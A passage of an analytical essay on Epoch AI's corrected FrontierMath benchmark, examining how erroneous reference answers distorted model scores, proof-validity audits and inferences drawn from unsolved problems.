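Version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and had corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These 147 problems make up 42% of the original 350, six times the original estimate. That is also about 30 more problems than the third announced in May, so the review must have found further errors after that announcement. Epoch AI has not published how many problems had a wrong reference answer and how many had an ambiguous question or a grading defect.

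Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that the models' ranking stayed similar while all scores rose. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* lists GPT-5.2 at 17% (8 of 48 problems) on the old Tier 4 at its highest effort setting. Epoch AI's model profile, *GPT-5.2*, lists it at 32% (13 of 41) on the new version.

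Removing seven bad problems can explain only a small part of the rise in GPT-5.2's score. Even if the model had failed all seven, its score would have risen only to 8 of 41, or 20%. Some of the five additional correct answers are probably ones that the old version would have marked wrong, though a different effort setting or ordinary variation between runs could also have contributed.

### What the errors do to earlier audits

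Auditors of correct answers read only the solutions that were marked correct. When a reference answer is wrong, this excludes solutions that prove the true answer and includes any that make the same mistake as the problem's author.

Random errors in the reference answers would shrink the sample but leave the validity rate about the same, if they removed rigorous and heuristic solutions in equal proportion. A more serious problem is that authors and models may make the same mistakes.

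In an invented example, a model attempts 100 problems, 20 of which have a wrong reference answer. On the other 80, it proves 24 answers and gets eight more from a pattern that is correct but unproved. On the 20 with wrong reference answers, it proves the true answer six times and repeats the problem author's error four times. The auditors therefore receive 36 answers marked correct, 24 of them with valid proofs, and report a validity rate of 67%. If the reference answers had all been right, they would have received 38 answers, 30 of them proved, and the rate would have been 79%. Nobody has measured how often models repeated an author's mistake on FrontierMath.

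An auditor who reads carefully could catch the four shared errors, but not recover the six missing proofs.

These corrections came after the authors' comments and the June 2025 review of o3-mini's traces. Version 2 corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers had been spread proportionally across sound and faulty problems, about six would have been to faulty ones. The real number is probably lower, since it is hard to match a wrong twelve-digit answer by accident.

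The errors also affect what we can infer from failures. By October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) had defeated every model in 127 runs. Version 2 later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (also 43%). The two groups probably overlap heavily, though they may not be identical, because a model is unlikely to give the reference answer when that answer is wrong. At the time, Epoch AI guessed that repeated runs of the same models would level off below 70%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 87% on the corrected problems, which were also a fairer test.

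One of Epoch AI's experiments from that October is weaker evidence against lucky guessing than it appears. Staff drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times, without a single correct answer. Taken alone, 1,000 failures in a row suggest that a failed attempt hits the right answer by luck less than 0.3% of the time. But if four or more of the ten problems were faulty, as the overall error rate would suggest, many of the attempts had little or no chance of being marked correct. Also, no model had ever solved any of these problems, so the easily guessed ones had already dropped out.

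The new reference answers are surely better, but they may not be fully independent of the models they are used to mark. AI systems helped to find the errors, and if a reviewing model and a tested model share a false assumption that the human reviewers missed, a reference answer could now depend on it. Epoch AI lists a best score of 100% on the corrected Tier 4, so at least one model's answers match all 41 private reference answers. If that model worked out the answers itself, its score is strong evidence that few of them are still wrong, since two independent solvers will rarely arrive at the same wrong large number. The score is not evidence that the model's reasoning was rigorous, and because no comments on its solutions have been published, it could have used shortcuts on any number of the 41 problems, from none to all.
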